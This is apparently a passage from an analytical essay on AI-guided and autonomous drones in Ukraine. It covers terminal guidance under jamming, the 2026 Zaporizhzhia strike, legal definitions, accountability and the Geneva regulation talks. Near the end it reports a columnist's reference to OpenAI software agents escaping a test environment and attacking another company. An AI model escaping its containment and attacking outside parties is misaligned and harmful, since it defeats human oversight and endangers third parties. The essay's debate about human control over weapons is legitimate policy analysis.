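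The Hornet is probably a better sign of change at the front. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes it as a propeller-driven attack drone with a two-metre wingspan, a range of more than 100 km and a price of $6,000. By spring 2026, Ukrainian units had been using it for some months against trucks on Russian supply routes, and the Azov Brigade released a video of one such hit that April. Brigades choose which strikes to publish, but the Hornet can reach trucks far behind the front, which DJ's quadcopters couldn't. The Hornet also fits the manufacturer's remark that guidance worked better on fixed-wing drones.

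Observers still describe a limited role for AI. Kostiuk and colleagues' 2026 study for the French think tank Ifri found that AI had served mainly as an enabler, and that it helped most by filtering drone video and other data so that commanders could act faster. More than a dozen people interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* indicated that no single weapon yet did everything from navigation to the strike without a pilot. Kryzhanivska's December 2026 account of Russian designs that choose their own targets suggests this may be changing. She also reported that Russia had begun sending dozens of jet-powered drones by day, although they work better at night, and that analysts thought the aim was to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If they are right, Russia was giving up some effectiveness to improve systems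 it did not yet consider finished.

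## Human control over drone strikes and the argument over regulation

People who disagree about whether a human controls a drone strike often have different parts of the strike in mind. A strike involves finding the target, approving the attack, steering the drone to the target, and calling the attack off if it looks like a mistake. The table shows who or what does each of these for the drones in Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala's report, for drones with terminal guidance, and for drones that select their own targets.

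| | Piloted FPV drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Drone that selects its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | People | People | Software, in an area that people chose |
| Approving the attack | A person | A person | People approve the area and the kind of target before launch, but not the particular target |
| Steering the last stretch | The pilot, or nobody if the link fails | Software | Software |
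| Calling it off | The pilot, until the link fails | The pilot, until the link fails | A supervisor if the drone has a working link, otherwise nobody |

### What jamming takes away

A typical FPV strike takes three to six people, according to CSIS, including a commander who decides whether to attack. When Russian jammers cut DJ's link, he could no longer steer his drone or abort the attack, but no machine took over either job. A drone that has lost its link is still dangerous, because it may be carrying three pounds of explosive, but it can't pursue anything. If its motors stop while it is flying 60 metres up at 60 miles an hour, it lands within about 95 metres, even if we ignore air resistance.

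With terminal guidance, a person still finds and approves the target, and can sometimes abort. In the test that Chivers watched for The New York Times, the pilot, Janusz, let the software steer the drone into a dive at the SUV and took back control just before impact. He could do this because nobody was jamming his signal. At Borysivka, Lipa lost his link to the drone during the dive. If a family had walked out of the building then, he could not have stopped the drone.

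The software doesn't check the pilot's judgment either. When Janusz turned his drone toward the van he was sitting in, the display briefly gave him the option of locking onto it too.

How long a drone flies with nobody able to stop it depends on how far it is from the target when the link fails. If a pilot locks on from 1 km, the average CSIS gave for combat, and loses the link at once, a drone moving at 60 miles an hour flies uncontrolled for 37 seconds. In that time a person could walk 50 metres, or a car in town could drive 500. At the same speed, the longest possible time without control was 11 seconds with the earlier lock-on distance of 300 metres, and is 75 seconds with the 2 km that NORDA claims. Better guidance therefore lets crews attack through heavier jamming, but it also lets them attack when they will lose the ability to abort much earlier.

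### Drones that choose their own targets

The best-documented case is an attack on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts think Russian operators programmed Molniya drones to fly to a place such as a gas station, where each drone picked its final target, such as a propane tank, by recognising the type of object.

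The drones had cameras but no antennas for talking to an operator. One of them killed the three people, and its group of about six sent no radio signals. This is strong evidence that nobody could approve or abort the attack after launch. It is weaker evidence that the drones chose what to hit, since a drone without an antenna could also fly to a single spot that a person had marked on a stored image. The code is better evidence of that choice. Ukrainian experts, who belong to one side in the war, said it showed the kinds of targets the software had learned to attack. The Times photographed the Nvidia minicomputers in two of the drones, but its article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

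It is also unclear whether the drone's choice of target caused the deaths. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, the immediate cause was bad steering, and a drone heading for a target that a person had marked could have crashed in the same place, although a pilot with a working link might have pulled up.

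Russia has another drone of this kind besides the Molniya, the V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone in combat, because intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. *Defining Autonomy*, also from CSIS, says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". Both can be true, because end-to-end autonomy would include planning the route and choosing how to strike, while the Pentagon's definition requires only that the weapon select and engage targets.

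Ukraine may have used such drones first. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, in which drones in a "Terminator mode" reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that ten drones took part and at least two people died. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that in the area his customers select, "we know everything will be dead." If these accounts are right, Ukraine ran the test within months of DJ's three missions, and the public did not hear of it for two years.

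Ukraine has since been testing systems that select targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Fedorov, with no reported deaths as of August 2026.

### Does an earlier choice count as control?

Much of the disagreement about terminal guidance is about whether the person who chose the target still controls the attack after the drone loses its link to the pilot. Armies have long acted as though that person does. A mortar bomb that travels 5 km spends about half a minute in the air, and the crew can't call it back. A pilot who locks on and then loses the link is in much the same position, but has usually had a better view of the target.

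But a mortar bomb lands roughly where the crew aimed it, while a guided drone follows the vehicle, even if a truck drives into a village during those 37 seconds. The software can also lose its target and steer at something else, as the Russian Lancet apparently did in 2024. The pilot's earlier choice therefore gives the pilot a good deal of control over a strike on an isolated bunker, but much less over one on a truck in traffic.

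The Pentagon's definition depends on who chose the target and ignores whether anyone can abort the attack. This makes sense if the aim is to record who chose the target, but it means that a semiautonomous weapon may be impossible to stop, even though someone may be able to stop an autonomous one.

The directive also doesn't ban either category. As Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes, it requires both to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording doesn't settle what level is appropriate when the link is likely to fail.

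The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify than the headlines suggest. Under the directive, the operator of a semiautonomous weapon can choose a specific group of targets. If Russian operators chose that gas station and sent the drone to hit any propane tank there, a lawyer could argue that the tanks were such a group and the drone was semiautonomous. The drone was autonomous if it would have attacked anything it had learned to target, wherever it found it. The experts' description of the code suggests that it was autonomous, but the answer depends on software that few people have examined.

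According to Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a UN expert group agreed on its own definition of autonomous weapons in 2026. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without operator intervention. Lundgren and Wood think this is far too broad, because a weapon built only to destroy equipment can kill people with falling debris. The Zaporizhzhia strike is a fairly good argument for keeping the definition broad, because the drone was apparently looking for tanks of gas and it killed three people.

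In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the American definition. The White House's 90-day deadline for a new directive expired in early September 2026. Lundgren and Wood were still quoting the 2023 text in November.

### Accountability after the link fails

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) give three reasons for wanting human control over weapons. A person can act as a fail-safe and prevent unlawful attacks, someone can be held accountable afterwards, and a moral agent makes the decision to kill or destroy. Lipa's strike at Borysivka largely met the last two aims, because he and his navigator examined a particular building and agreed to attack it, but they lost the fail-safe when the link dropped. A drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia has no fail-safe after launch, and the people responsible for it approve an attack without seeing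 exactly what it will hit.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that this leaves a gap in the law. Once a drone is jammed, he writes, only what people did before launch matters for liability. International criminal law requires intent, so a court is unlikely to convict a commander whose drone unforeseeably kills someone while nobody is watching. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He wants a binding treaty with enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build the systems.

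This is persuasive for drones that search for a kind of target, but it doesn't fit terminal guidance. Lipa locked on after launch, while looking at the building on a live feed, and that choice is evidence of what he intended. Investigators can also sometimes verify what drones saw or targeted on jammed missions, although Castellanos-Jankiewicz says this becomes impossible. Another drone livestreamed the Borysivka strike, and investigators could look at the images and code on the minicomputer from Zaporizhzhia because it was unencrypted. An army that wanted to avoid investigation could encrypt its drones' minicomputers.

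He acknowledges the opposing view, that commanders who deploy a weapon are already responsible for what it does. On that view, a court can judge a commander for sending a drone into a city with orders to find propane tanks, and what the drone does afterward doesn't excuse that decision. The law would then need better enforcement more than new concepts. But proving that a commander was reckless may be very hard if even the engineers can't predict what the software will do.

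### The moral line and the stronger enemy

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told The New York Times that the ability to select targets autonomously is "a moral line that should not be crossed". One reason to draw the line there is that a person choosing a truck on a screen may notice that it is an ambulance, or that the men beside it have their hands up, and can refuse to attack. Software that has learned to recognise trucks may miss both, and every copy will tend to make the same mistake. A commander who needs a person to choose each target is also limited by how many people are available and willing.

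Asaro's line would permit most of the drones described so far, including Lipa's Bumblebee. It isn't based on the assumption that people choose well. Chivers points out that guided missiles and bombs under human control have often hit the wrong places and killed innocent people, often with nobody held accountable.

Developers in Ukraine mostly respond by pointing to the threat they face, which makes the harm from not building the weapons real and immediate to them. Oleksiy Babenko, the chief executive of Vyriy, told AI-arms makers in Kyiv that robots might kill them in 50 years but the Russians would do it in one, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in *AI in warfare* (2026). Nazar Bigun, who co-founded NORDA and writes its attack software, told Chivers, "I think we created the monster". He still works on the software and often visits a military cemetery in Lviv that filled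 up in December 2025 with almost 1,300 graves.

That is a very good argument for terminal guidance, but a weaker one for letting machines select targets. A person chooses the target in most of the products that Vyriy, NORDA and Azhnyuk's The Fourth Law sell, so these companies can defend their products without defending drones that select their own targets. Such drones would help Ukraine make up for its shortage of soldiers, and that benefit could be large. But Russia can copy a cheap weapon, and it has more people and money to make them.

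The survival argument is also hard to confine to one country or war. Chivers notes that coders anywhere could modify many of the inexpensive Ukrainian systems that now allow human override.

### Supervision under time pressure

In *Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, argues that keeping a person formally in charge may achieve little if that person has no time to think. Its main evidence comes from the Patriot air defence system in the 2003 Iraq war. When a Patriot battery accidentally shot down a British Tornado jet, the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The US Army then had crews keep launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. In a second friendly-fire accident, an officer ordered launchers to the ready position as a preparation, which automatically triggered an attack.

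The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. It says people need about three seconds to gain minimal awareness of a situation, and that their awareness keeps improving until about seven seconds. One of the studies behind these figures tested drivers in automated cars. Judging whether a blurred figure on a drone feed is a soldier trying to surrender could well take longer.

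FPV pilots can face similar pressure. NORDA's early modules could lock on from 400 metres. If jamming ruined the picture at 300 metres, a pilot flying at 60 miles an hour had less than four seconds to choose a target, which is below the proposed minimum. With a lock-on distance of 1 km, the same pilot has 26 seconds. Longer-range guidance can therefore improve the decision to attack, but it also allows a longer period in which nobody can call the attack off.

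A five-second rule would do little about a drone with no antenna, because no operator can reach it during those five seconds. The proposal also lets commanders waive the rule when a mission requires it, provided they notify Congress. Heavy jamming is an obvious reason to waive it, so the rule might not apply in the conditions DJ faced. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the best military case for autonomy, but recognises that the human fail-safe is missing in the same situation.

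### How advocates have used the coverage

No analyst or campaigner appears to have cited Gibbons-Neff by name in this argument. Advocates draw on other reporting, especially the Times's August 2026 coverage of Zaporizhzhia, which was published after he left the Ukraine beat. Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses that coverage to argue that the law can't easily assign blame, and Rosenquist (2026) uses it in *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* to call for international red lines.

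Rebecca Gordon, in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), takes her account of the Zaporizhzhia attack from two Times articles dated 24 August. She compares the attack with an incident in which OpenAI's software agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company, and writes that armed AI agents are already escaping the constraints that armies place on them. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia doesn't support that claim. The drone may have made a terrible mistake, but somebody built it without an antenna, and it flew to the area its operators had programmed.

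The neglect of *Jamming* is understandable because campaigners want examples of machines that kill, and the drones it describes mostly failed to hit anything. It would be more useful to people explaining why armies want autonomy. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes that case partly with a 2016 study by a Pentagon advisory board, but DJ's black screen would have been a much more vivid example.

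### The Geneva decision

Governments discussed regulation at a November 2026 conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

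ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The rules could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because governments that had talked for more than a decade now have a task and a date, but a country that dislikes the result can still block it or insist that it be voluntary.

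Negotiators will have to decide how to regulate drones that lose contact with their operators. Rules that cover only weapons that select their own targets will not restrict terminal guidance, even in strikes that nobody can abort. Requiring a working abort link throughout the attack would forbid terminal guidance under jamming, even though armies buy it mainly to work under jamming, and neither Ukraine nor Russia is likely to accept that during the war. A compromise would be to limit how long or how far a drone may fly after a person last confirmed the target, though inspectors would find this hard to check.

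An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) partly blames the years of deadlock on the phrase "meaningful human control", which states have used to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. In the lost-link case, two diplomats could agree on every fact about the Borysivka strike and still disagree about whether Lipa's control was "meaningful".

President Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that there was a real chance that AI, and not only people, would decide what happens on the battlefield from the next year, according to Skai.gr's *Ζελένσκι στον ΟΗΕ* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Зеленський* (2026) reported that he said the war should end before then. He was appealing for help to end the war, so he had good reason to make the danger sound close. But his own forces were already testing drones that select targets, so he was better placed than most to know.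 If he is right, these weapons will be in regular use a year before the Geneva text is due.
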